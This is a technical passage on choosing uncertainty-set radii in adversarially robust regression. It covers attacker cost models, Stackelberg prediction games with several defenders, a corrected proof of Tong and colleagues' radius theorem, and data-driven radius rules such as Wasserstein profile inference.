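Computing time is not much of an obstacle either. Wei, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Complexity Algorithm for Stackelberg Prediction Games with Global Optimality*, solved a problem with 30,000 features and 15,000 data points in 0.7 seconds on a laptop, although almost all entries in the data table were zero.

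The better argument for a radius is that the exact solution relies on the attacker doing what the defender expects. If every producer raises their score by exactly 1, the defender can correct the scores by subtracting 1 from each. *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs* (Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld, 2024) notes that in classification, too, a defender who anticipates the response perfectly loses no accuracy to it under common cost functions. But subtracting 1 would make an honest producer's score 1 too low. A symmetric uncertainty set doesn't require the defender to assume the direction of the attack.

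### Hard budgets and nearby targets

An attacker with a hard budget has no reason to push the prediction past the target, so it moves by

$$\min\bigl(\varepsilon\|\theta\|,\ |z-\hat y|\bigr).$$

Suppose a wine's true score and its prediction are both 5, $\|\theta\| = 1$, and the producer has a budget of 3 but wants a predicted score of only 6. The producer uses a third of the budget to move the prediction to 6, which gives a squared error of 1. The robust objective assumes that the prediction moves by the full 3, which gives a squared error of 9.

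The robust objective also overstates the benefit of shrinking the coefficients here. If the defender cuts $\|\theta\|$ from 1 to 1/3, the worst case falls from 9 to 1. But the producer can still get the 6 by using the whole budget, so the real error doesn't change. Shrinking protects the defender only once $\varepsilon\|\theta\|$ drops below the gap. Until then, it reduces accuracy on honest wines without preventing the manipulation.

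An attacker who pays for changes behaves differently. Such an attacker always stops short of the target, so any shrinkage helps at least a little. For a given model and input, the defender can still convert a budget into the cost coefficient that leads to the same attack:

$$\lambda = \|\theta\|\Bigl(\frac{|z-\hat y|}{\varepsilon} - \|\theta\|\Bigr),$$

provided the budget is too small to reach the target. With a gap of 4 and $\|\theta\| = 1$, a budget of 1 corresponds to $\lambda = 3$ and a budget of 2 to $\lambda = 1$. The match breaks as soon as the defender refits the model. After halving the coefficients, the attacker with a budget of 1 gets to 5.5, but the one with $\lambda = 3$ only to 5.31. For small coefficients, the budget attacker's effect shrinks in proportion to $\|\theta\|$ and the paying attacker's in proportion to its square.

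So a defender who replaces a cost with a fixed budget will tend to underrate how much shrinking the coefficients discourages the attacker.

A third kind of attacker cares only whether the score crosses a threshold, such as the 7 a wine might need for a medal. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld study this attacker, who makes a change only if it alters the outcome and costs less than the outcome is worth. If crossing the threshold is worth $u$ and a change costs $\lambda\|x'-x\|^2$, the longest change worth making is $\sqrt{u/\lambda}$. This is a true hard budget because it doesn't depend on the model.

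The limit can also be larger than the earlier bound. With $\lambda = 3$ and $u = 16$ (the squared gap between 5 and 9), it is 2.3, twice the earlier 1.15. Against a model with $\|\theta\| = 1$, the medal-seeking producer makes a change of 2, at a cost of 12, and reaches the required 7, while the producer who minimizes squared distance from a 9 stops at 6. The factor of one half in the earlier bound comes from diminishing returns near the target, so it is unsafe to use when the prediction feeds into a yes-or-no decision.

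### One radius, or one for each input

How the gap varies between inputs depends on what the attacker wants. Researchers have modeled several attackers using wine data. Tong and colleagues have sellers who want a score five standard deviations (about 4 points) above the true one, capped at 10. Wang and colleagues have a "modest" producer who wants every wine to score at least 6 and a "severe" one who wants at least 8. Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2019), in *Gradient Methods for Solving Stackelberg Games*, have a rival brand that hacks the scoring system and wants every wine to score 0.

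Here is what these targets mean for two wines that the model scores correctly, with $\lambda = 1$ throughout:

| Attacker | Target for a wine scored 5 | Radius from the bound | Target for a wine scored 8 | Radius from the bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tong and colleagues, sellers | 9.05 | 2.0 | 10 | 1.0 |
| Wang and colleagues, modest | 6 | 0.5 | 8 | 0 |
| Wang and colleagues, severe | 8 | 1.5 | 8 | 0 |
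| Naveiro and Ríos Insua, rival | 0 | 2.5 | 0 | 4.0 |

Changing only the attacker's target changes the radius for the first wine by a factor of five. The good wine needs no protection from producers but the most protection from the rival.

When the target equals the true score, an attack helps the defender. If the model gives an 8-point wine a 7, the producer pushes the score up towards 8, and the attacked error is $1-w$ times the clean one.

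The defender can use a separate radius $\varepsilon_i$ for each training input instead of a single radius for all of them. The robust objective is then the average of $(|r_i|+\varepsilon_i\|\theta\|)^2$, where $r_i$ is the residual. The defender knows the true scores in the training data, so they can compute each gap there. Prediction uses only the fitted coefficients, so they don't need to know anyone's target at that stage.

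If the defender wants a single radius, the largest $\varepsilon_i$ is too cautious for the average error. Expanding the square gives a middle term that depends on the mean of the radii and a last term that depends on the mean of their squares, as long as the radii are unrelated to the size of the errors. The right single radius therefore lies between the mean and the root mean square. Tong and colleagues drew 3,000 malicious files for their PDF experiment, with targets 5.3 points below the true score, and 3,000 harmless files, with targets equal to the true score. With $\lambda = 1.5$ (one of their guesses), an accurate model and one defender, the bound is 2.2 for malicious files and 0 for harmless ones. A shared radius should then be between 1.1 and 1.5.

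### Measuring the cost and the target

The cost coefficient $\lambda$ is the price of a squared unit of change divided by what the attacker would pay to bring the prediction one squared point closer to the target. If the change costs 3 dollars and the squared point is worth 1 dollar, $\lambda$ is 3. If the squared point is worth 10 dollars, $\lambda$ is 0.3, even though tampering costs the same. The defender therefore needs to know both what tampering costs and how much the attacker values moving the prediction.

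Most of the regression studies measure neither the attacker's cost nor the target. Wang and colleagues try 40 values of $\lambda$ between 0.001 and 0.75. For a gap of 0.25 in their rescaled scores, the bound is 0.14 at $\lambda = 0.75$ and 4.0 at $\lambda = 0.001$. Their eleven features are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so two wines can be at most 3.3 apart. A bound of 4.0 therefore covers attackers who could turn any wine in the data into any other.

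Tong and colleagues suggest estimating the attacker's parameters from past attacks, but they simulate the estimates, guessing a $\lambda$ of 0.5 for wine, 0.1 for house prices and 1.5 for PDF files. They deliberately chose an unrealistic target for wine so that the attacked data would differ clearly from the clean data. Naveiro and Ríos Insua assume that the defender has some information about the attacker's costs, and then vary the cost of changing the data. As this cost falls, the error of ordinary ridge regression grows, while the error of a defender who knows the cost stays almost constant. None of these studies gives a hard budget in natural units, such as grams of sugar or kilobytes of padding.

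The best measurements come from a field experiment in Nairobi. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020) describes how 1,557 people installed a smartphone app that imitated those used to decide on small loans from how applicants use their phones. In some weeks the app offered each person a random rate for one behavior, such as 3 shillings for every text sent in the evening, and in others it offered no incentive. How much the behavior changed at each rate gives the cost of changing it, assuming that cost rises with the square of the change. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026) reports the costs.

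Sending texts had an estimated cost of 0.035 cents per squared text, and making calls cost about 14 times as much. For a typical participant, a reward of one cent per text or call brings in roughly 29 extra texts a week but only two extra calls. At the other extreme, the estimate for spending more time near the research office is over 180 billion cents per squared percentage point, presumably because nobody responded to the incentive.

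Asking people is much easier than paying them, so Björkegren and colleagues also ran a survey with hypothetical questions. It put the cost of a text at 3.8, about 110 times the measured value. A defender who used that figure would set the radius for texts about ten times too small. The survey was still useful for predicting income. When people could see the scoring formula, the predicted error was 3.88 dollars with an ordinary lasso, 3.64 with a model based on survey costs and 3.59 with one based on measured costs. The survey costs gave no improvement in predicting test scores.

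Malware authors won't take part in an experiment like this, so the defender has to rely on past attacks. But a single attack isn't enough to identify both $\lambda$ and the target. Suppose an attacker moved a prediction from 5 to 6 against a model with $\|\theta\| = 1$. An attacker with $\lambda = 3$ and a target of 9 would do that, but so would one with $\lambda = 1$ and a target of 7.

More attacks help if the attacker has the same target for every input. The first attacker would move a prediction of 3 by 1.5 and the second would move it by 2, so two attacks are enough in principle. If the target is always a fixed distance from the true score, as for the PDF files, an accurate model has the same gap between prediction and target for every input, and more attacks on that model don't help. The defender then needs attacks on two models with different coefficients. A defender who can't determine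 the attacker's goal can put a probability distribution on it, as *Bayesian Games for Adversarial Regression Problems* (Großhans, Sawade and colleagues, 2013) does.

All this assumes that the defender knows what the input looked like before the attack, which they often won't. Björkegren and colleagues give a method that estimates the costs and the original behavior together from data that people have already manipulated, but it only works if the rewards for each behavior vary at random. For most defenders that would mean using slightly different models on different inputs. But the method doesn't require following the same people over time. When the researchers kept just one random week per person, the estimates averaged over many such draws were almost perfectly correlated with those from the full data.

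### When some features are cheaper to change

The differences between texts and calls show why a single $\lambda$ can be misleading. Let $\lambda_j$ be the cost coefficient of feature $j$. The same derivation as before gives

$$w = \frac{S}{1+S}, \qquad S = \sum_{j=1}^d \frac{\theta_j^2}{\lambda_j},$$

and the attacker now changes feature $j$ in proportion to $\theta_j/\lambda_j$. With equal costs, $S$ is $\|\theta\|^2/\lambda$ and the old formula returns.

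With the toy coefficients $(0.6, 0.8)$, a prediction of 5 and a target of 9, an attacker facing a cost of 3 for both features raises the prediction to 6. If the cost for script code drops to 0.3, the attacker adds 3.3 standard deviations of script code and 0.4 of embedded objects, which raises the prediction to 7.3.

A defender who averaged the two costs would get a radius of 1.6, less than half the length of the real change. Using the lower cost for both features gives 3.7, which is large enough to cover the real change, but the uncertainty set then also contains a change of 3.7 in embedded objects. The defender would shrink the coefficient on embedded objects to guard against that change, even though it would cost the attacker 40 and hitting the target exactly is worth only 16.

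The solution is again to scale the features by effort, this time using the square root of each feature's cost. If the defender multiplies each feature by $\sqrt{\lambda_j}$ before measuring the change, the attacker's scaled change is never longer than $|z-\hat y|/2$. In the example, this allows a change of up to 3.7 in script code alone or 1.15 in embedded objects alone. The worst case in this set moves the prediction by 2.38, close to the attacker's actual 2.34. A feature that nobody can alter has an infinite cost and drops out of $S$, so the defender can use it freely. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld derive the same kind of penalty for classifiers, a dual norm in which features with lower costs weigh more.

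They also prove that for any two different sets of relative costs, there is some distribution of data on which a classifier can be perfect under the first set, but every such classifier is no better than a coin flip under the second. The theorem needs a distribution built for the purpose, and it depends on classifiers having a sharp boundary that people either cross or don't. Regression is less sensitive to getting the costs wrong. In the wine example with $\|\theta\| = 1$, if the true $\lambda$ is 2.7 instead of 3, the attacked prediction is 6.08 instead of 6.

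Features that people can't always change one at a time are a harder problem. The Nairobi app tracked both evening texts and total texts, so an extra text in the evening raised both counts. Björkegren and colleagues set all such interactions between costs to zero when they estimated the costs. A defender who does the same will add up separate costs for features that the attacker can change with a single action, and the radius will come out too small.

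## The radius formula for several defenders, and what its proof shows

A malware author who sends the same file to many companies has to get it past all their scanners with one set of changes. Tong and colleagues' game models this situation and gives a formula for the size of the uncertainty set in terms of the attacker's cost, target and attack share. The formula's proof has a gap, and fixing it usually makes the set much smaller.

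### One change against k models

First, $k$ defenders fit their models $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_k$ at the same time and on the same training data. The attacker then sees all the models and chooses a single new input $x'$ for each file, minimizing

$$\sum_{j=1}^k (x'^\top\theta_j - z)^2 + \lambda\|x'-x\|^2 .$$

(Norms in this section are again $\ell_2$.) The attacker's objective counts the cost of the change once but its benefit $k$ times. If all defenders use the same coefficients, the sum is $k(x'^\top\theta - z)^2$, and dividing the objective by $k$ gives the one-defender problem with cost coefficient $\lambda/k$.

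The earlier formulas therefore still hold once $\lambda$ is replaced by $\lambda/k$. With $\lambda = 3$ and $\|\theta\| = 1$, the producer who wants a 9 for a wine that scores 5 reaches 6 against one model. Against five rating sites that all use this model, the producer behaves as if $\lambda$ were 0.6 and reaches 7.5. The bound on the length of the change grows with $\sqrt k$, from 1.15 to 2.6.

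Each defender wants a small expected squared error on the training data, given the attack share $q$.

### From the game to one convex problem

The attacked inputs depend on everybody's coefficients through a matrix inverse, which makes the exact game hard to analyze. Tong and colleagues replace defender $i$'s cost with a simpler expression that they derive as an upper bound:

$$\|y - X\theta_i\|^2 + \frac{q}{\lambda^2}\|z-y\|^2\sum_{j=1}^k(\theta_j^\top\theta_i)^2 + \text{constant}.$$

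Here $y$ and $z$ are the lists of true values and targets for all $n$ data points. The product $\theta_j^\top\theta_i$ measures how far a change aimed at model $j$ also moves the prediction of model $i$. It is zero if the two models share no features. The constant doesn't affect which coefficients are best, so the proof omits it.

Tong and colleagues then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of models where no defender can lower their own cost by switching alone. They prove that the approximate game has exactly one equilibrium, in which all defenders use the same coefficients, even though the penalty falls when models differ. The proof requires that no feature is a weighted sum of the others.

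A shortcut shows where the equilibrium comes from. Write $a = q\|z-y\|^2/\lambda^2$ and consider the single function

$$\sum_{i}\|y-X\theta_i\|^2 + a\Bigl(\sum_i\|\theta_i\|^4 + \sum_{i<j}(\theta_i^\top\theta_j)^2\Bigr).$$

Its slope with respect to $\theta_i$ is the same as the slope of defender $i$'s own cost, so at its minimum no defender wants to move. With all the coefficients equal, the bracket contains $k$ terms from the first sum and $k(k-1)/2$ from the second, or $k(k+1)/2$ in total. Dividing by $k$ leaves the convex problem that Tong and colleagues solve:

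$$\min_\theta\ \|y-X\theta\|^2 + c\|\theta\|^4, \qquad c = \frac{q(k+1)\|z-y\|^2}{2\lambda^2}.$$

Each defender can solve this without seeing the others' models. However, they must all have the same data and the same beliefs about $q$, $k$, $\lambda$ and $z$, which is a strong assumption for competing companies.

The equilibrium also gives less protection than the defenders would choose together. If they picked a common model to minimize their total approximate cost, the factor would rise from $(k+1)/2$ to $k$, or from 3 to 5 for five defenders. A defender acting alone ignores that larger coefficients in their own model encourage changes that hurt the other defenders.

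### How c responds to the assumptions

Halving $\lambda$ or doubling the distance between the targets and the true values quadruples $c$. Doubling the attack share doubles $c$, and going from one defender to five triples it.

For five defenders, assuming $\lambda = 0.5$ and $q = 0.8$ gives

$$c = \frac{0.8\times 6}{2\times 0.25}\,\|z-y\|^2 = 9.6\,\|z-y\|^2 ,$$

while $\lambda = 1$ and $q = 0.4$ give $1.2\,\|z-y\|^2$. Being wrong by a factor of two about both the cost and the attack share therefore changes $c$ by a factor of eight.

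The fitted model changes much less. The toy PDF model has true coefficients $(0.6, 0.8)$, noise variance 0.25 and unlimited data. If every target lies 4 points from the true score, the best coefficients are $t$ times the true ones, where $2(c/n)t^3 + t = 1$. The value of $t$ is 0.27 for the smaller $c$ and 0.14 for the larger, so multiplying $c$ by eight roughly halves the coefficients.

Because the penalty contains the fourth power of $\|\theta\|$, it shrinks quickly as the coefficients shrink and, unlike a large fixed radius, never makes them all zero. This suits an attacker who is penalized for making changes, because that attacker's effect on the prediction also shrinks quickly with the coefficients.

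### The uncertainty set

In their Theorem 6, Tong and colleagues connect this penalty to robust regression. They state that the equilibrium coefficients also minimize the worst value of $\|y-(X+\Delta)\theta\|^2$, where $\Delta$ is a table of changes to the whole data table. The uncertainty set contains every $\Delta$ with

$$|(\Delta^\top\Delta)_{ij}| \le c\,|\theta_i\theta_j| \quad\text{for all features } i \text{ and } j .$$

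Most of these conditions are redundant. The entry with $i=j$ is the squared length of column $j$ of $\Delta$, so its condition limits the changes to feature $j$ to a length of $\sqrt c\,|\theta_j|$ over the whole data set. The conditions with $i\neq j$ then hold automatically, because the inner product of two columns can't exceed the product of their lengths. The set is therefore the per-feature set of Xu and colleagues, with limits proportional to the coefficients.

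That makes it an odd uncertainty set, because it changes as the defender fits the model. Doubling the coefficient on script code doubles the assumed change in script code, and a feature with a zero coefficient is assumed not to change at all. A defender can't write the set down or compare it with what attackers can do until the coefficients are known.

### The gap in the proof

The proof needs the worst squared error over this set to be $\|r\|^2 + c\|\theta\|^4$, where $r = y - X\theta$ is the list of residuals. To get there, it uses the inequality

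$$\|a+b\|^2 \le \|a\|^2 + \|b\|^2 .$$

But the left side expands to $\|a\|^2 + \|b\|^2 + 2a^\top b$, so the inequality fails whenever $a$ and $b$ point in broadly the same direction. An attacker looking for the worst change will align them this way.

One file with one feature is enough to check this. Let $x = 1$, $y = 3$ and $c = 1$. The best coefficient for the convex problem is $\theta = 1$, because the slope of $(3-\theta)^2 + \theta^4$ is zero there, and it leaves a residual of 2. The set allows $x$ to change by up to 1 in either direction. According to the theorem, the worst squared error is $4 + 1 = 5$. But if an attacker changes $x$ from 1 to 0, the prediction is 0 and the squared error is 9.

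The exact worst case over the set is

$$\bigl(\|r\| + \sqrt c\,\|\theta\|^2\bigr)^2 ,$$

which follows from the result of Xu and colleagues with the limits $\sqrt c\,|\theta_j|$. They minimize the length of the residuals instead of its square, and for lengths the triangle inequality $\|a+b\|\le\|a\|+\|b\|$ is always true. They also point out that the squared and unsquared problems agree only up to a change in the penalty weight. Tong and colleagues follow the same proof but square the length and keep the weight.

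Tong and colleagues make a second slip in the other half of the proof, where they construct a change that is supposed to reach the worst case. They omit the minus sign that Xu and colleagues put on their version, so the change pushes the predictions towards the true values. In the example, it raises $x$ from 1 to 2, which lowers the squared error from 4 to 1.

Since $(a+b)^2$ is never more than $2(a^2+b^2)$, the true worst case is at most twice the stated one. The equilibrium model therefore has some robustness over the stated set, but it isn't generally the best model for that set. With $c = 1$ in the example, the robust problem has its minimum at $\theta = 0.5$, not at 1.

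### The corrected constant

The equilibrium coefficients do solve a robust problem of the same form, only with a different constant $c'$. To find it, compare the slopes of the two objectives. At the equilibrium,

$$2\|r\|\,\nabla\|r\| + 2c\,\|\theta\|^2\,\nabla\|\theta\|^2 = 0 ,$$

where $\nabla$ stands for the slope with respect to $\theta$. The robust problem with constant $c'$ minimizes $\|r\| + \sqrt{c'}\|\theta\|^2$, so its solution satisfies

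$$\nabla\|r\| + \sqrt{c'}\,\nabla\|\theta\|^2 = 0 .$$

Dividing the first equation by $2\|r\|$ shows that the two agree when

$$\sqrt{c'} = \frac{c\,\|\theta\|^2}{\|r\|} .$$

Both problems are convex, so matching slopes are enough as long as the residuals aren't all zero. In the one-file example, $\sqrt{c'}$ is $1/2$. Minimizing $(3-\theta)+\theta^2/2$ gives $\theta = 1$, and the model is actually optimal for a set that allows changes of up to 0.5 instead of 1.

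In general, every limit in the set is $\sqrt{c}\,\|\theta\|^2/\|r\|$ times its stated size, so the covered set is smaller than stated whenever the penalty $c\|\theta\|^4$ is below the residual sum of squares $\|r\|^2$.

Here are the two sets of assumptions again for the toy PDF model. The size of an uncertainty set is the root mean square change per file when every feature changes by its limit.

| | $\lambda = 1$, $q = 0.4$ | $\lambda = 0.5$, $q = 0.8$ |
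|---|---|---|
| $c$ divided by $\lVert z-y\rVert^2$ | 1.2 | 9.6 |
| Share of true coefficients kept | 27% | 14% |
| Mean squared residual | 0.79 | 0.99 |
| Penalty per file | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Size of the set as stated | 1.17 | 1.75 |
| Size of the set after correction | 0.41 | 0.43 |

The set grows by about 5% from the first column to the second, but a defender making that change would think it had grown by half.

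The toy model isn't an unlucky case. At the minimum, scaling all the coefficients slightly up or down can't help, which gives $\hat y^\top r = 2c\|\theta\|^4$, with $\hat y = X\theta$. For the penalty to reach $\|r\|^2$, the product $\hat y^\top r$ must be at least $2\|r\|^2$, and so $\|\hat y\|$ must be at least $2\|r\|$. Then

$$\|y\|^2 = \|\hat y\|^2 + 2\hat y^\top r + \|r\|^2 \ \ge\ (4+4+1)\|r\|^2 .$$

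If $y$ is measured from its mean, this means the shrunken model must still explain at least eight ninths of the variance in the training data. Any model that explains less covers a smaller set than the one in the theorem, whatever the defender assumed about the attacker.

A fixed set is easier to interpret, because a real attacker's abilities don't depend on the defender's coefficients. If the defender freezes the limits at their final values, the penalty on feature $j$ becomes its limit times $|\theta_j|$. Matching slopes again gives limits of $2\sqrt{c'}\,|\theta_j|$, twice those of the moving set. The same coefficients are also optimal for a Frobenius ball, the limit on the total squared change to the data table, with radius

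$$\rho = \frac{2c\,\|\theta\|^3}{\|r\|} .$$

Dividing this by $\sqrt n$ gives a root mean square change per file, which is 0.83 in the first column of the table and 0.86 in the second. Both are close to 0.89, the radius at which this kind of limit makes all the coefficients zero. This is why an eightfold increase in $c$ adds so little to the covered set.

To use the formula, a defender can fit the model with $c$, calculate $\rho/\sqrt n$, and ask whether attackers could plausibly make larger changes than that.

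### The same step in the approximation

The faulty inequality also appears earlier in the argument, in Lemma 3, which Tong and colleagues use to derive the penalty in the approximate game. For one defender, the lemma states that the sum of squared errors after the attack is at most

$$\|r\|^2 + \|z-y\|^2\Bigl(\frac{\|\theta\|^2}{\lambda}\Bigr)^2 .$$

Suppose a single wine has a true score of 5, a prediction of 6 and a target of 8, and let $\|\theta\|^2/\lambda = 0.1$. The attacked prediction is the weighted average $(6 + 0.1\times 8)/1.1 = 6.18$, so the squared error is 1.40. The lemma's bound is $1 + 9\times 0.01 = 1.09$. The attack raises the squared error from 1 to 1.40, which is more than four times the increase of 0.09 in the lemma's bound.

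The bound does hold when the residuals are orthogonal to the target offset, that is, when $\sum_i r_i(z_i-y_i) = 0$. An unpenalized intercept makes the training residuals sum to zero, so a model with one meets this condition if the attacker wants to shift every score by the same amount. The wine sellers come close to this, except that their targets are capped at 10.

The PDF attacker is a worse case. Only the malicious files have targets below their true scores, and a model with shrunken coefficients tends to score those files too low, so its errors are already in the direction the attacker wants. With half the files malicious, an offset of 5.3 points and a mean squared error of 1, a weak attack breaks the bound once the malicious files score about 0.4 too low on average.

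With several defenders, the penalty in the approximate game can also be smaller than the squared error under attack, even if the predictions are perfect before the attack. Suppose five identical models give a wine its true score of 5, the target is 8, and $\|\theta\|^2/\lambda = 0.1$ as before. The attacked prediction is $(5+0.5\times 8)/1.5 = 6$, a squared error of 1. The penalty, with its constant left out and $q = 1$, is only $5\times 0.01\times 9 = 0.45$.

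The reason is that the attacker's incentives from the five models add up before the error is squared, whereas the penalty adds up five separate squares. For accurate models and weak attacks, the square of the sum $\sum_j\theta_j^\top\theta_i$ would be the better approximation. It leads to the same convex problem with $c$ multiplied by $k$, which would raise the larger of the two constants above from 9.6 to 48.

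For strong attacks, the penalty instead overstates the damage. An attacker never pushes a prediction past the target, and *Solving Stackelberg Prediction Game with Least Squares Loss* shows that the attacked error approaches $\|z-y\|^2$ as the coefficients grow. The penalty $c\|\theta\|^4$, however, grows without limit. With five identical, accurate models, the approximate cost overstates the damage once $k\|\theta\|^2/\lambda$ exceeds $\sqrt5 - 1$, or about 1.24.

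Tong and colleagues' Theorem 2, which states the bound for the whole game, survives in a technical sense because of its additive constant. They restrict the coefficients to a bounded region, where the missing terms can't exceed some finite number, and a large enough constant covers them. But on a bounded region that trick would rescue *any* continuous penalty, including no penalty at all. The theorem therefore gives no reason to prefer this one. (The results on the unique equilibrium aren't affected, since they concern the approximate game as defined.)

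For one defender there is a better repair. Doubling both terms of the lemma gives a bound that is always true:

$$2\|r\|^2 + 2\|z-y\|^2\frac{\|\theta\|^4}{\lambda^2} .$$

If the attacker changes every input ($q = 1$), this is twice the objective that Tong and colleagues minimize for $k = 1$, so the same coefficients minimize both. If the attacker changes a smaller share, the defender also has to count the clean inputs, and the correct weight on the penalty is $2/(1+q)$ times the original $c$, an increase of only 11% at $q = 0.8$.

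### Later work on the game

The paper's entry in the conference proceedings, where Tong and colleagues published it in 2018, lists no correction.

Researchers have since made the most progress on the version with one defender, which can be solved without the approximation. *Solving Stackelberg Prediction Game with Least Squares Loss* credits Bishop and colleagues (2020) with the first exact method, which had to solve several tens of large optimization problems for each fit. Wang and colleagues reduced these to one, making the calculation up to 20,000 times faster. *Error Analysis of Spherically Constrained Least Squares Reformulation* (Li and Liu, 2024) studies a later reformulation of the problem on a sphere. Wei and colleagues cite it as showing that the reformulation's estimation error is bounded under certain assumptions about the data.

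Several defenders can also use these methods if they agree on one model and expect the attacker to change every input. As shown above, they then face the one-defender problem with $\lambda/k$, so they can solve it exactly. This gives the best common model, but a defender might still gain by deviating from it.

*Multiplayer Performative Prediction* (Narang, Faulkner and colleagues, 2022) studies a more general game in which the data depend on all the models in use. Its methods can find Nash equilibria efficiently only when the game is monotone, a condition related to the one behind the uniqueness proof above. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) studies the same game and gives the example of navigation apps, whose recommendations jointly determine everyone's commute time. Drivers aren't trying to get a particular prediction, so a defender who wanted a radius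 from this framework would still have to specify the attacker's goal and the cost of making changes.

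## Radii set from the data instead of from an attacker

A defender who knows nothing about the attacker's goal or costs can still set a radius from the training data, using one of several rules that statisticians have devised. These rules give a radius that deals well with noise in the training data, but that noise is unrelated to how far an attacker can change a file.

### The noise rule

Suppose the true scores follow a linear model plus noise, $y = X\theta_0 + e$, where $\theta_0$ holds the true coefficients. In a sample of 100 files, a worthless feature will have a correlation of around 0.1 with the noise by chance. Among 135 worthless features, the largest such correlation is typically about 0.28. Ordinary least squares gives these features nonzero coefficients, which add error on new files.

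A large enough penalty on the coefficients keeps this under control. For a limit on each input, Stefansson and colleagues require

$$\varepsilon > \frac{2\,\|X^\top e\|}{\|e\|_1},$$

where the numerator uses the norm of the attacker's limit. This is closely related to the radius at which all coefficients become zero. If no feature had any real effect, $y$ would equal $e$, and robust regression would discard every feature from a radius of $\|X^\top e\|/\|e\|_1$ upwards. The rule asks for twice that.

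The factor of two comes from the proof, which compares the fitted coefficients with the true ones. For each unit of distance from the true coefficients (in the dual norm), fitting the noise can lower the sum of squared errors by at most $2\|X^\top e\|$. Each unit of extra coefficient size adds about $2\varepsilon\|e\|_1$ to the penalty. Under the rule, this reduction is less than half the added penalty, and the rest of the penalty keeps the fitted coefficients from growing much beyond three times the size of the true ones. Ribeiro and colleagues proved the original version, for $\ell_\infty$ changes, with a 3 in place of the 2.

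The defender can't observe $e$ but doesn't need to know how large it is, because doubling all the noise doubles both the numerator and the denominator, leaving the ratio unchanged. By contrast, the matching result for the lasso requires a penalty weight above $3\|X^\top e\|_\infty/n$, so a defender has to estimate the noise level first. Robust regression adjusts automatically because its penalty already contains the average absolute error, which grows with the noise.

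What remains is the number of data points and the number of features. Take standardised features, $\ell_\infty$ changes and normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. Each entry of $X^\top e$ then has a standard deviation of $\sigma\sqrt n$, and the largest of the $d$ entries stays below $\sigma\sqrt{2n\log(d/\gamma)}$ with probability at least $1-2\gamma$. The denominator is close to $0.8\,\sigma n$. Dividing one by the other gives

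$$\varepsilon \approx 2\sqrt{\frac{\pi\log(d/\gamma)}{n}} .$$

Because of the logarithm, the radius depends only weakly on the number of features. With $\gamma = 1/60$, increasing the number of features from 135 to 13,500 raises the radius by about a quarter, while a hundredfold increase in the number of files cuts it to a tenth.

At any radius that satisfies the rule, Stefansson and colleagues bound the mean squared difference between the fitted model's predictions and the true model's predictions on the training inputs by

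$$6\varepsilon\,\|\theta_0\|_*\,\frac{\|e\|_1}{n} + 2\varepsilon^2\|\theta_0\|_*^2 .$$

If the radius shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$, this bound does too. A faster rate of $1/n$ also holds for $\ell_\infty$ changes, provided the features aren't too close to copies of one another.

Their simulations show both rates. In the fast case, the model had ten independent features, five of which had a coefficient of 3. In the slow case, they used two features and raised the correlation between them as the sample grew, from 0.95 at 4,096 data points to 0.97 at 10,240. The error fell at the predicted rate for the per-input limit and for three kinds of shared budget. The slow case is rather artificial, since collecting more data doesn't normally raise the correlation between two real features.

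In practice the constant in the rule is too cautious. Ribeiro and colleagues tested the idea on a data set of 504 wheat lines, predicting a trait of the plants from their genomes. They replaced the unknown noise with random normal numbers $\xi$ and set the radius to $0.5\,\|X^\top\xi\|_\infty/\|\xi\|_1$. The resulting model predicted about as well as a lasso with a cross-validated penalty weight. However, they chose the 0.5 by experiment after finding that 3 was too conservative, so the method still involved some tuning. (With a factor below 1, robust regression would keep some features even if the data were pure noise.)

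### Wasserstein profile inference

Blanchet, Kang and Murthy (2016), in *Robust Wasserstein Profile Inference and Applications to Machine Learning*, treat the radius as something like the width of a confidence interval. The true coefficients are almost never the least-squares solution for a sample, because the noise in the sample correlates slightly with the features. One can therefore ask how far the data would have to move, in Wasserstein distance, for the true coefficients to fit best.

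The profile function $R_n(\theta)$ is the smallest squared distance from the observed data to a distribution in which the prediction errors of the coefficients $\theta$ are uncorrelated with every feature. The radius is the square root of the 95th percentile of $R_n(\theta_0)$, where $\theta_0$ is the vector of true coefficients. This is the smallest radius for which, with 95% confidence, the uncertainty set contains at least one distribution whose best coefficients are $\theta_0$.

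In the simpler case of an average, the distance is the size of the sample average's error. If a sample of PDF scores averages 5.30 and the true average is 5.56, the smallest change that corrects the sample is to raise every score by 0.26. The 95th percentile of this distance is the ordinary margin of error, which is $1.96\times2.66/10 = 0.52$ for 100 scores with a standard deviation of 2.66.

For regression, Blanchet and colleagues derive an upper bound that requires neither the true coefficients nor the noise level. With $\ell_\infty$ changes and normal noise, it gives

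$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\pi}{\pi-2}}\;\frac{m}{\sqrt n},$$

where $m$ is the 95th percentile of the largest absolute value among $d$ normal variables with the same covariances as the features. A defender can find $m$ by simulation. The paper's introduction gives the factor without its square root. That looks like a slip, because the theorem behind it bounds the squared radius, and it would make the radius 66% larger. The radius applies to a set with a shared root-mean-square budget, so it is also the penalty weight for the square-root lasso.

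The upper bound can be very loose. In the toy example with true coefficients $(0.6, 0.8)$, noise variance 0.25 and $\ell_2$ changes, the exact limit gives a radius of 0.11 for 100 files, while the upper bound gives 0.41. The exact value is smaller because the features are informative, with coefficients large enough that a small change in the features shifts the errors a lot. Blanchet and colleagues suggest estimating the coefficients first and putting them into the exact formula.

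An older approach makes the set large enough to contain the true distribution of the data, and the required radius shrinks only as $n^{-1/d}$. With 135 features, going from 100 files to a million would reduce this radius by 7%, whereas the profile radius would fall to a hundredth of its size. The profile radius shrinks faster because it has to cover only $d$ coefficients rather than a whole distribution. In experiments on simulated and real data, Blanchet and colleagues found that their radius performed about as well as cross-validation, without fitting the model at many candidate radii.

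### When the number of features grows too

The usual $1/\sqrt n$ results hold the number of features $d$ fixed as the sample size $n$ grows. In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Estimation in High Dimensions*, Aolaritei, Shafiee and Dörfler (2022) instead let both grow in a fixed ratio $d/n$, with independent, normally distributed features. They prove that the squared error of the fitted coefficients, divided by $d$, converges to a value that can be found by solving an optimisation problem with at most four scalar unknowns, however many features the model has.

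A defender can therefore calculate the error for many radii and choose the one with the lowest error without fitting any models. Unlike the noise rule, this calculation requires knowing the distribution of the noise and of the true coefficients.

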